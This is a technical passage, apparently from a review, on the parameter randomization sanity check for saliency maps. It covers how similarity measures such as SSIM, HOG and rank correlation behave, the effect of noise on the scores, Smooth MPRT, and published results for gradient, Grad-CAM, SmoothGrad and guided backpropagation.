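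SSIM comes from research on image quality and compares the maps patch by patch. For one patch, let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the mean scores in the two maps, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ the standard deviations, and $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance. Then

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_A\mu_B}{C_1 + \mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2} \times \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

The left-hand factor compares average brightness, and the right-hand factor compares contrast and pattern. Software multiplies the two in a window around every pixel and averages the results. Adebayo and colleagues used a 5-pixel window, while the original version uses an 11 × 11 pixel window that gives more weight to the centre.

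The constants $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the width of the range of possible values, prevent division by zero. For maps between 0 and 1, $L = 1$ and the constants are 0.0001 and 0.0009. For maps between −1 and 1, $L = 2$ and the constants are four times as large. Second-moment scaling has no fixed range, so a tester who uses it has to choose $L$ and should state the choice.

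Nilsson and Akenine-Möller criticize SSIM for reacting very unevenly to changes in brightness. With $L = 1$, a flat patch that changes from 0 to 0.1 has an SSIM of 0.01, but one that changes from 0.8 to 0.9 has an SSIM of 0.99. Many saliency maps are close to zero almost everywhere, and that is where small changes lower SSIM the most. In one of their photographs, SSIM also stayed close to 1 along the edges although the error was large all over the image. This is a problem for the randomization test, which is supposed to expose maps that merely trace edges.

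SSIM can also be high for two signed maps with opposite signs. *DSSIM* (2022), a paper on SSIM for scientific data, explains that the index lies between −1 and 1, equals 1 only for identical images, and is negative only if the covariance is negative. The last property assumes that no pixel value is negative. In a signed map, the left-hand factor can be negative too, and the product of two negative factors is positive. For example, if a patch has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2 and all its signs are reversed, the factors with $L = 2$ are −0.996 and −0.914, so the SSIM between the patch and its opposite is 0.91.

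HOG summarizes the outlines in an image. At each pixel, it finds the direction in which brightness changes fastest and how strong the change is. These are gradients of the map itself, not of the class score. HOG then divides the map into cells, 16 × 16 pixels in the 2018 experiments, and adds up the change in each direction within each cell. It uses neighbouring cells to adjust these totals for local contrast. The similarity between two maps is the Pearson correlation between their lists of adjusted totals.

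HOG captures the edges and textures in each part of the map. It largely ignores small shifts within a cell and the overall level of the scores. The usual version also treats opposite gradient directions as the same, so it does not distinguish a bright line on a dark background from a dark line on a bright one.

| Measure | Depends on | Unaffected by | Value if all signs reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
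| Spearman, signed maps | Order of the scores | Size of the differences, layout of the pixels | −1 |
| Spearman, absolute maps | Order of the absolute scores | Signs, size of the differences, layout of the pixels | 1 |
| SSIM | Mean, contrast and pattern of each patch | Arrangement of the patches | Anywhere from near −1 to near 1 |
| HOG correlation | Direction and strength of edges | Overall level, which side of an edge is brighter | 1 |

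Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM and HOG without taking absolute values. Even so, the last column shows that only the signed Spearman correlation reliably detects changed signs.

### What unrelated maps score

A similarity of 0.3 after randomization is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated maps would score. Adebayo and colleagues estimated this floor with 50 images from the ImageNet validation set. They compared saliency maps with random masks, in which every pixel is an independent draw, and also compared random masks with each other:

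| Maps compared | Spearman, signed | Spearman, absolute | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and Gaussian mask | −0.00049 | 0.00032 | −0.0016 | 0.00027 |
| Integrated gradients and Gaussian mask | 0.00084 | 0.00059 | 0.0048 | 0.00018 |
| Gradient × input and Gaussian mask | 0.00081 | 0.00099 | −0.0024 | 0.00023 |
| Two Gaussian masks | 0.00018 | 0.00043 | −0.0013 | 0.00023 |
| Two uniform masks | 0.00016 | −0.0015 | 0.078 | 0.00076 |

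Nearly all the values are within 0.005 of zero. The exception is the HOG correlation of 0.078 between uniform masks, which Adebayo and colleagues do not explain. The calibration shows that these measures do not give high values to every pair of maps, so if guided backpropagation keeps a high SSIM after randomization, its maps from before and after must have something in common.

Similarities between the maps may not come from the learned weights. Maps from a trained and a random network share the input image and the saliency method, while a mask of independent pixels shares neither. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied MNIST images by random vectors and found an average rank correlation of 0.42 between the absolute products, even after leaving out the black pixels. For a method that multiplies by the input, 0.4 can therefore be the lowest rank correlation to expect.

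Rank correlations between coarse maps are noisier than those between full-resolution maps. A Grad-CAM map with 14 by 14 cells has at most 196 independent values, and enlarging it doesn't add any. The rank correlation of two unrelated lists of 196 values has a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.003 for a full map of 89,401 independent pixels. A single Grad-CAM comparison can therefore easily reach 0.1 by chance.

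A tester can estimate the lowest similarity to expect from a method by comparing the trained network's map for one image with the random network's map for another. These maps share the method's typical smoothness and mix of signs, but neither image nor weights. Comparing maps of the same image from two independently randomized networks shows how much similarity the image, the architecture and the method produce without training. A high score in this second comparison does not make a high score in the randomization test acceptable, since an edge detector, which ignores the weights, would score exactly 1 in both.

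*Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) instead sets the threshold near the top of the scale, counting a method as sensitive to a layer if resetting that layer brings SSIM below 0.99. The threshold comes from a table that relates SSIM to how similar people perceive images to be. It identifies maps that look the same to a viewer, but a method whose maps keep an SSIM of 0.95 after every reset would count as sensitive to every layer, even though 0.95 is far above any plausible floor.

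### How noise lowers the score

Binder and colleagues showed that a method can reach the floor without explaining anything. Their Theorem 1 concerns one patch in two maps $A$ and $B$, for instance from the trained and the randomized network. It holds the patch means fixed and assumes that the covariance is not negative. The expected absolute value of SSIM is then lowest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

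$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

The covariance appears only in the numerator $2\sigma_{AB} + C_2$, which is smallest at $\sigma_{AB} = 0$. The factor for the means is at most 1 in absolute value, because $2|\mu_A\mu_B|$ never exceeds $\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2$. Dropping that factor leaves the bound.

With $C_2 = 0.0009$ and both standard deviations equal to 0.1, the bound on SSIM is 0.0009 / 0.0209, or about 0.04. Noise drawn independently for each network has zero expected covariance with any other map, so its SSIM is about 0.04 or lower.

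In practice, maps are closer to a mixture of noise and a fixed picture. Suppose a method draws the same edges whatever the weights, and adds noise that changes with the weights. In one patch, the edges have a variance of 0.001 and the noise has a variance of 0.009. Each map then has a variance of 0.01, and the covariance between the two maps is 0.001, all of it from the edges. If the means are equal, SSIM is (0.002 + 0.0009) / 0.0209 = 0.14. Without the noise, SSIM would be 1 and the method would clearly fail the test.

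Earlier research found that the gradients of deep ReLU networks fluctuate from one input to the next much like random noise, an effect known as gradient shattering. Binder and colleagues argue that gradient shattering also affects gradient × input and, to a lesser degree, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of randomizing the model from the effect of noise in the maps, so it should not be used to rank methods. Hedström and colleagues respond with a version of the test that averages out noise before comparing the maps.

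Other measures have the same problem. Binder and colleagues prove the corresponding result for Spearman correlation, where the minimum under the same kind of assumption is 0. They also prove one for mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the scores. For maps scaled by their second moment, zero covariance gives the largest possible MSE, which is 2 if the means are close to zero. In their experiments, gradient and integrated gradients had an MSE close to 2. They find this suspicious, but a noise-free method would reach the same value if its maps before and after randomization were completely unrelated.

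The bound also depends on the scale of the maps. If a few extreme pixels compress the rest of the map until the standard deviations in a typical patch are only 0.01, the bound rises to 0.0009 / 0.0011 = 0.82. Two unrelated maps can then look similar because their variances are small compared with $C_2$. With $L = 2$, the bound is 0.15 for standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.95 for 0.01. SSIM values from studies with different scaling or constants are therefore not directly comparable.

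### When the measures disagree

Two measures can give different results for the same pair of maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports both rank and Pearson correlation for a classifier called HiT. Randomizing HiT's final linear layer lowered the rank correlation more than the Pearson correlation. One possible reason is that Pearson correlation uses the actual scores, so a few very high scores that stay in place can keep the correlation high while the order of the other pixels changes.

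Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, provides a more extreme case. qZACH-ViT is a small classifier for medical images that divides each image into 196 patches and computes the evidence for a class in every patch. These values form a built-in saliency map. Angelakis compared it with maps from other methods, before and after complete randomization, on 28 images from seven datasets. Besides cosine and rank correlation, he measured how many of the top 10 per cent of patches the two maps share, which is about 0.10 by chance:

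| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output responds. Its map and the built-in map hardly changed after randomization as measured by cosine similarity, but rank correlation and overlap showed that almost none of the original order remained.

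Two maps can have a high cosine similarity even when they rank the patches very differently, because the scores are all positive and nearly equal. The built-in map passes its evidence through a softmax, which makes every value positive and the sum 1. For example, the four-patch maps (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) and (0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28) rank the patches in opposite order, so their rank correlation is −1. Their cosine similarity is still 0.98, because both are close to the flat map (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

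For two maps with positive means, let $v$ be the standard deviation divided by the mean, the same for both, and let $r$ be their Pearson correlation. Then

$$\cos(A, B) = \frac{1 + r v^2}{1 + v^2}$$

If the scores have a standard deviation of 20 per cent of their mean, two uncorrelated maps have a cosine similarity of 1 / 1.04 = 0.96, about the value in the table. Correlations avoid this because they subtract the mean.

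Angelakis concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth, non-negative maps, and takes the low rank correlation and low overlap as evidence that the built-in map depends on the weights. He also calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method under all his measures. The table supports this claim for cosine similarity, but integrated gradients has an overlap of 0.225, the highest of the four methods shown.

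Rank correlation has the opposite weakness on such maps. If all 196 scores lie within a fraction of a per cent of each other, tiny differences determine their order. Randomization can then scramble that order completely, even though the map looks the same even grey before and after.

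## Results for gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

In the summary of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues name only the gradient and Grad-CAM as passing. They also report results for SmoothGrad, VarGrad and a method that learns which part of an image to hide, but they don't say whether any of these passes the parameter randomization test. They plot the similarity scores as curves without a table, so the findings are available as descriptions and captions rather than exact values.

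### The 2018 verdicts

On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation between gradient maps drops to about zero almost as soon as the cascade has randomized the top layers. The correlation curves for integrated gradients and gradient × input coincide with the gradient's, but the summary does not list those two methods as passing. The gradient map also changes visibly, while the other two still show the bird's shape after several blocks of randomization.

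"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" states in a single sentence that Grad-CAM's maps are sensitive. The evidence comes from the convolutional networks, since a multilayer perceptron has no feature maps for Grad-CAM to use. However, in the SSIM plot for Inception v3, Grad-CAM scores highest along with guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed, so a tester using only SSIM would have failed Grad-CAM as well.

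The coarseness of Grad-CAM maps may explain their high SSIM. The last feature maps of Inception v3 have 8 by 8 cells, so after enlargement to 299 pixels the centres of neighbouring cells are about 37 pixels apart. If two neighbours differ by 0.2, the standard deviation within a 5-pixel window between them is only about 0.008. With $C_2 = 0.0036$, the SSIM factor for contrast and pattern is then about 0.97 even for two unrelated patches. Only the factor for average brightness can fall much lower, and it is 0.8 for patches with means of 0.3 and 0.6. High SSIM is therefore weak evidence against Grad-CAM, and rank correlation is the better measure.

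Adebayo and colleagues report that the results of independent randomization correspond to those of cascading randomization. They comment separately on other methods but not on the gradient or Grad-CAM, so the verdicts on these two under independent randomization are based on that general statement.

SmoothGrad's clearest result comes from the data randomization test, in which the networks trained on shuffled labels fitted more than 95 per cent of their training set. The gradient maps and their SmoothGrad variant underwent "substantial changes". But both networks in that comparison have trained weights, so the result does not show what happens when the weights are random. The paper's theory covers only the simplest case, a linear model. Its gradient is the same at every noisy copy of the input, so SmoothGrad returns the weights themselves and passes the parameter randomization test.

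Later summaries omit this distinction. A table in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of saliency methods, marks SmoothGrad as passing both tests and cites only the 2018 paper. It marks the Grad-CAM family as partial because its variants differ, although the 2018 summary lists Grad-CAM as a pass. The review does warn that results depend on the implementation, architecture and dataset.

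VarGrad appears in the 2018 appendix, in plots for the MNIST CNN under both cascading and independent randomization, again without a verdict. It also measures something different from the gradient. Close to an image $x$, the gradient at a noisy copy is roughly $\nabla S_c(x) + Hg$, where $g$ is the noise and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient itself is the same in every copy and drops out of the variance, which leaves

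$$E_{\text{VG}}(x)_i \approx \sigma^2 \sum_j H_{ij}^2$$

For a linear model, the Hessian $H$ is zero, so the VarGrad map is blank before and after randomization. In a ReLU network, the variance comes from units that the noise switches on or off. VarGrad can therefore fail the test even when the gradient passes.

The last of the three is the perturbation method of Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi. It searches for a small, smooth mask that lowers the class score as much as possible when the masked part of the image is blurred or removed. The appendix shows its maps and rank correlations under cascading randomization but does not include an interpretation of them. A tester would need two controls to interpret them, one for the preference for small, smooth masks, which does not depend on the weights and can make any two masks alike, and one for the starting point of the search, which can make two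 masks for the same network differ.

### From the workshop paper to the conference paper

A few months before reporting that the gradient passed the test, Adebayo and colleagues had used it as an example of insensitivity in a workshop paper. They ran the cascade on the same Inception v3 network, using 200 ImageNet images from ten classes. The rank correlations for the gradient and integrated gradients fell at first, but then showed "remarkable consistency" as they reset the middle blocks. The paper also reports that the "input-output gradient" changed more than any other method as the cascade reached the lower layers. It does not define this term, but the most natural reading is the plain gradient, which would already make the gradient the most sensitive method in the study.

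The conference paper mainly changed the similarity measures. The workshop paper used a single rank correlation and did not state whether it kept the signs of the saliency values. The conference paper reported separate correlations for signed and absolute values, and added SSIM and HOG. It also tested Grad-CAM on its own, which the workshop paper had included only as part of guided Grad-CAM, so there is no earlier Grad-CAM result to compare with.

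Adebayo and colleagues also changed their explanation. In the workshop paper, they split a network into lower layers $g$ and upper layers $f$, and conjectured that a saliency map depends essentially on $g(x)$ alone. This cannot be literally true for the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f(g(x))$ contains the derivative of $f$ as a factor, so resetting the upper layers generally changes the map. The conjecture is more plausible for absolute maps, which show the gradient's magnitude but not its sign.

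The conference paper is therefore compatible with the earlier observation that gradient maps keep some of their order, but it shows that this order does not extend to the signs. Most users display gradients as absolute maps, so the consistency that the workshop paper reported still matters to them.

### Why signed gradients lose their similarity

The signed correlation drops because of how the output weights are randomized, which has little to do with what the network learned. In the ReLU network described earlier, the gradient map is $M w_L$, where $w_L$ is the vector of output weights and $M$ is the product of the matrices before it. If the tester draws random output weights $r$ from a distribution symmetric about zero, such as the truncated normal used in 2018, then $r$ and $-r$ are equally likely. They give the maps $Mr$ and $-Mr$, whose rank correlations with the original map are equal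 in size and opposite in sign. The signed correlation therefore averages exactly zero over draws.

This holds at every step of the cascade, for any image and however well the network was trained. The gradient should pass the test, since its map depends on the output weights. But an average of zero gives no information about the lower layers, and it would be zero even if the gradient had no noise.

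The spread between draws is more informative than their average. Suppose five draws of the output weights give signed correlations of 0.7, −0.6, 0.8, −0.7 and −0.2. Their average is zero, but the map has kept much of its pattern, with its sign flipped in three of the five draws. If all five values were within 0.02 of zero, the pattern would be gone. The average absolute correlation is 0.6 in the first case and at most 0.02 in the second, so it distinguishes the two.

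Even if a saliency map loses its pattern when the weights are randomized, that pattern may not have reflected the model, because noise from gradient shattering can by itself bring the similarity between the maps close to zero. One control is to compare the trained network's map for an image with its map for a copy with imperceptible noise added. If those two maps are nearly unrelated, a low similarity after randomization does not show that the learned weights mattered.

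*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the backward pass as a set of random paths from the output down to the pixels, and measures the distance between two networks' paths on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no path in common). During a cascade, this distance jumped at the first reset layer and then stayed near the value for two fully random networks. Images whose paths changed more did not clearly show larger changes in their gradient maps, and the rank correlation between the two kinds of change was at most 0.19 in absolute value. This is only weak evidence of noise, because the distances were all close to a plateau and varied too little for a correlation to be easy to detect.

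### Smooth MPRT

Hedström and colleagues tried to remove the noise before making the comparison. MPRT is their abbreviation for the model parameter randomization test, and their version, Smooth MPRT, works as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the input $x$ and add separate random noise to each, which gives $\hat x_1, \dots, \hat x_N$.
2. Compute the trained network's map for every copy and average the $N$ maps.
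3. Reset a layer, compute the new network's map for every copy, and average these maps too.
4. Compare the two averages, then reset the next layer and repeat from step 3.

With $e_i$ for the trained network's map of copy $i$, $\hat e_{l,i}$ for the map after randomization up to layer $l$, and $\rho$ for the similarity measure, the score is

$$\hat q = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat e_{l,i}\right)$$

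In the previous section's mixture of edges and noise, the edges had a variance of 0.001 and the noise a variance of 0.009, which gave an SSIM of 0.14. Averaging 50 copies with independent noise reduces the noise variance to 0.00018 and leaves the edges unchanged. The SSIM rises to (0.002 + 0.0009) / (0.00236 + 0.0009) = 0.89, so a method that had seemed to pass the test now clearly fails it.

Hedström and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using 1,000 ImageNet images, the bottom-up order and SSIM. They tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies. The results for gradient-type methods changed sharply up to about 50 copies and only slightly after that, so they recommend $N = 50$ as a compromise between accuracy and computation. For VGG-16, which has 16 layers with weights, this means 17 × 50 = 850 maps per image instead of 17.

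The supplement gives the standard deviation of the SmoothGrad noise as 0.2 divided by the range of the input values. However, it cites the SmoothGrad heuristic, which sets the noise to a fraction of that range and would mean multiplying instead. For a normalized image with a range of 4.4, the standard deviation is 0.88 if one multiplies and 0.045 if one divides. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which formula the code uses.

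Averaging made the gradient-type methods look considerably worse because it greatly increased their SSIM after randomization. It hardly changed the SSIM of guided backpropagation and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The largest SSIM gap between any two methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

Noise had made the gradient look better, but about nine tenths of the largest gap between methods remained without it. That counts against the idea that noise causes most of the differences between methods. It does not fully support the 2018 contrast between the gradient and guided backpropagation, because the largest gap may be between other methods. Randomizing the layers from the bottom up had also brought the methods closer together before any averaging. Hedström and colleagues stress that the margins are small. They add that all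 the methods they tested changed to some degree, so all of them pass if a map only has to react to the weights at all.

Hedström and colleagues caution that Smooth MPRT overlaps with SmoothGrad, one of the methods it tests. Both average over noisy copies of the input, so applying Smooth MPRT to the signed gradient is the same as applying the ordinary test to SmoothGrad. The higher scores can therefore mean that SmoothGrad is less sensitive to the weights than the gradient is, rather than that the gradient passed the ordinary test falsely. When Smooth MPRT evaluates SmoothGrad, the averaging happens twice. Hedström and colleagues used 20 copies for SmoothGrad and 50 for the test, so each map is an average of 1,000 gradients.

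They also point out that noise is arguably part of a method. A user who looks at a single gradient map sees the noisy version, so a score for a cleaned-up map may not describe what the user sees. Cleaning up the map also requires choosing a noise level and a number of copies, and a suitable noise level may be hard to find for data such as climate measurements.

Hedström and colleagues tested whether Smooth MPRT is more reliable than the original test by perturbing inputs and weights, either slightly or severely. A good test's scores and rankings should stay stable under slight perturbations and change under severe ones, and a summary score from 0 to 1 measures how well a test meets these criteria. Smooth MPRT scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of saliency methods. In 11 of those 12, the difference was smaller than the larger of the two standard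 deviations, so the evidence for an improvement is modest.

### Results from newer networks

A study of crop disease provides one of the few printed tables for SmoothGrad under cascading randomization. Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, trained MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, to recognise 38 classes of healthy and diseased leaves. They reset it from the top down and computed the average rank correlation with the original maps for 40 images of apple leaves:

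| Layers reset so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| Also block 18 | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| Also blocks 14 to 17 | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| Also blocks 10 to 13 | 0.145 | 0.234 |
| Also blocks 6 to 9 | 0.178 | 0.202 |
| Whole network | 0.177 | 0.256 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its map. The first two rows show that the map depends little on the output layer. But image structure alone cannot explain the high correlations in those rows, since the image is the same in every row and the correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.32 once blocks 14 to 17 are randomized. The high correlations more likely come from trained features in the middle of the network. They also depend on using absolute maps, because the correlation for signed SmoothGrad maps would average zero from the first row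 on, for the same reason as for signed gradients.

Grad-CAM keeps a correlation of 0.39 in the first row because resetting the output layer leaves the feature maps intact. MobileNetV2 averages each feature map over all positions and passes the averages to the output layer, so Grad-CAM's weights $\alpha_k$ are proportional to the output weights. For example, if two three-cell feature maps are (4, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0), output weights of 1 and 0.5 give the map (5.5, 2, 0), up to a constant factor. Random weights of 0.5 and −0.2 give (1.4, 0.1, 0), which ranks the cells in the same order. Random weights of −0.5 and 0.2 make every cell zero or negative, so the final ReLU leaves a blank map. Rank correlation is undefined for a blank map, so a tester has to decide how to count such cases and should report how many there were.

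Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, ran a different version of the test on networks that classify photographs of pets. They reset ten randomly chosen layers and measured the change as one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the maps, so that 0 means no change. They used 32 images for each of three random seeds:

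| Network | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.788 | 0.619 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.848 | 0.593 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.998 | 0.904 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.890 | 0.575 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.729 | 0.534 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.740 | 0.570 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 0.832 | 0.693 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 0.785 | 0.571 |

The last two networks are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In all eight networks, Grad-CAM changed less than the gradient and the three other methods in the study did. Its low resolution accounts for part of the difference. A Grad-CAM map from a ResNet has 7 by 7 cells at this image size, and two unrelated lists of 49 values have an absolute correlation of about 0.12 on average, so unrelated maps would score about 0.88 rather than 1. The pretrained ResNet-50 reaches that level, but the ResNets trained from scratch score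 only around 0.6.

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture but were trained differently. Pretraining raised Grad-CAM's score from 0.593 to 0.904, which is more than the difference between Grad-CAM and the gradient in either network. A conclusion about Grad-CAM based on one set of weights may therefore not hold for another, even in the same architecture.

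## Results for guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM

Adebayo and colleagues report that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail the test. In their conference paper, neither method's maps changed during cascading randomization, on any architecture or dataset. Independent randomization also left the maps almost unchanged, whichever layer was reset. A software bug exaggerated these results. Guided backpropagation does react to a network's lower layers, so the failure has held up only for the upper layers.

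### The 2018 results and their correction

For the network that estimates children's ages from X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues call the guided backpropagation maps from before and after the complete reset "virtually indistinguishable". A doctor who saw only the second map could not have told from it that the network was unable to estimate age.

The example is a single image without a similarity score. It also depends on resetting the lower layers, where the 2018 code had a bug. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) ran the cascade themselves and got guided backpropagation maps that looked different from the published ones. They confirmed that the bug kept the maps of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM identical when the cascade reached the early layers.

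Adebayo and colleagues have since published a correction alongside their code. They withdraw the claim that guided backpropagation is completely invariant to the weights, and write that resetting the lower layers distorts its maps. They maintain that the method is invariant to the higher layers and that their overall findings stand. They do not mention the X-ray, so it is unclear whether the two maps for it would still look the same with the corrected code.

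They also point out that the map from a fully random network still looks very similar to the input image, so a network that has learned nothing can produce a convincing map. This similarity does not determine the test result, because the maps from the trained and random networks can both resemble the input image while differing from each other.

An experiment from before the conference paper already pointed to the corrected result. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, reset different parts of VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and looked at the guided backpropagation maps for a photograph of a tabby cat:

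| Layers with random weights | Guided backpropagation map |
|---|---|
| None | The cat, with some of the background gone |
| The top five | Almost the same |
| More and more of the layers below | More and more of the background returns |
| All 16 | Every fine detail of the photograph |
| Only the first | Blurry |
| Only the fifth | Sharp, with much of the background |
| Only the eleventh | Sharp, without the background |

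The first four rows amount to a cascade, which can randomize nearly a third of the layers, including those that distinguish between classes, before the map visibly changes. The last three rows show independent randomization, and they contradict the 2018 report that the choice of layer makes almost no difference. These are visual judgements of a few pictures, but they agree with the correction.

### Why guided Grad-CAM fails too

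Guided Grad-CAM fails the test even though Grad-CAM, one of its two factors, passes, because Grad-CAM contributes no fine detail. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's 64 cells are spread over 89,401 pixels, so its values are practically constant across a few neighbouring pixels. Any pattern at that scale therefore comes from guided backpropagation.

Suppose three neighbouring pixels have guided backpropagation values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, and Grad-CAM gives that part of the image a value of 0.9. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two, which gives 0.72, 0.09 and 0.54. If randomizing the output layer lowers the Grad-CAM value to 0.3 and leaves guided backpropagation unchanged, the product becomes 0.24, 0.03 and 0.18, which is the same outline at a third of the strength.

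Guided Grad-CAM should therefore be somewhat more sensitive than guided backpropagation. Random output weights can dim one region of the Grad-CAM map, brighten another or, through the final ReLU, set part or all of the map to zero. The 2018 wording is therefore hard to take literally, since a product changes when only one of its factors does. Either the changes in Grad-CAM were mild, as its high SSIM on Inception v3 might suggest, or the bug, which also affected guided Grad-CAM, hid some of them.

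The negative result applies to the fine detail, which is all that guided Grad-CAM adds to Grad-CAM. For example, a cat's stripes would probably appear in a guided Grad-CAM map even if the output weights were random, so seeing them there is not good evidence that the network relied on them. The coarse Grad-CAM factor can still support the claim that the evidence lies somewhere around the cat.

### How guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

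Take a network with one hidden layer. Let $v_i$ be the output weight of hidden unit $i$ and $u_i$ the weight that connects the unit to a particular pixel. The two methods give that pixel the values

$$\text{gradient} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} v_i\, u_i, \qquad \text{guided backpropagation} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)\, u_i$$

Replacing the output weights with random draws centred on zero makes positive and negative terms in the gradient equally likely, so they tend to cancel. Guided backpropagation discards every negative $v_i$, so the output weights cannot make the remaining terms cancel. These terms add up to roughly the same total for every draw.

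Suppose, for example, that 100 units are active, that their weights to the pixel have mean and standard deviation $\mu$, and that the output weights $v_i$ are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The mean of $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)$ is $c/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40c$, and its variance is $c^2(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2\pi}) \approx 0.34c^2$. Across draws, the guided value then has a mean of $100 \cdot 0.40c\mu \approx 40c\mu$. Since the squares of the 100 weights add up to $200\mu^2$, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.34 \cdot 200}\, c\mu \approx 8.3c\mu$, or about 21 per cent of the mean. The gradient has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $14c\mu$, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative.

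A second pixel whose weights average $\mu/2$ would get a guided value of about $20c\mu$, half as bright as the first, again for nearly any draw. The picture depends on the weights below the reset layer and on which units the image activates. The output weights affect little besides its overall brightness.

This works only if the active units agree about a pixel. If their weights averaged zero, the guided value would be as erratic as the gradient. Nie and colleagues explain why they agree even when the lower layer is random as well. A convolutional unit looks at a small patch $y$ of the image through a filter $w$ and is active only if $w \cdot y > 0$. Random filters point in all directions, but this condition selects the ones that lean towards the patch. When one averages over the selected filters, everything at right angles to $y$ cancels, and a faint copy of the patch remains. If all weights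 have standard deviation $c$, the average contribution of a filter is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(v)\big] \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[w\, \mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, \frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

For the gradient, the first factor is the average of $v$, which is zero, so the copy disappears. For guided backpropagation, the copies from all the patches overlap and add up to a picture of the input. Nie and colleagues state this as a theorem. In a random network with one convolutional and one fully connected layer, and with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the image, whichever class is being explained. Because the formula divides each patch by its length, dim patches count as much as bright ones, so the map has more even contrast than the original image.

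The number of filters matters because the copy is faint. For random 3 × 3 filters over three colour channels and an evenly lit patch, the average weight of an active filter is only about 0.15 standard deviations. With 100 active units, the guided value would then vary by about 95 per cent between draws of the output weights, rather than 21. But each pixel belongs to nine overlapping patches, which raises the number of terms to 900 and lowers the variation to about 32 per cent. Nie and colleagues estimate that an accurate copy needs at most on the order of a thousand filters of this size per layer.

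A fully connected layer needs far more units, because each one takes the whole image as input. With $N$ random hidden units and an input of $p$ numbers, the part of the guided map that copies the input is about $\sqrt{N/p}\,/\,\pi$ times as large as the noise. Nie and colleagues used 4,096 hidden units on a 224 × 224 colour image, where this ratio is 0.05, and got only noise. A convolutional network with 256 filters gave a recognisable cat. On smaller images, even 70,000 fully connected units could not match 64 convolutional filters.

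This makes the 2018 results on the multilayer perceptron hard to explain. A single random hidden layer of 2,500 units, the size of that network's first layer, has a ratio of 0.57 on MNIST, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.5 between the guided map and the digit. Such a map should show the digit along with a lot of noise. If only the upper layers are reset, the perceptron's maps could still stay nearly unchanged, because the trained bottom layer would determine them. But "no change" after a full reset is hard to reconcile with the theory.

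A trained network does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because its weights are not independent random numbers. Nie and colleagues offer a less formal explanation for trained networks. Trained filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so patches without edges activate few of them and are missing from the visualization. Higher convolutional layers remove more patches, which is why the visualization for the trained VGG-16 shows the cat with only part of its background. They argue that guided backpropagation from any unit in the first fully connected layer then produces practically the same picture. Adding these pictures together with positive weights doesn't change the picture, so the layers above can't alter it.

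For the last step, they show that the weights entering two randomly chosen units have nearly identical histograms. That is not enough by itself, because two units can have the same spread of weights attached to different features. Their direct measurements are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two random classes and measured the distance between them. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation, in both the trained VGG-16 and one with random weights. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

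### Other modified backpropagation methods

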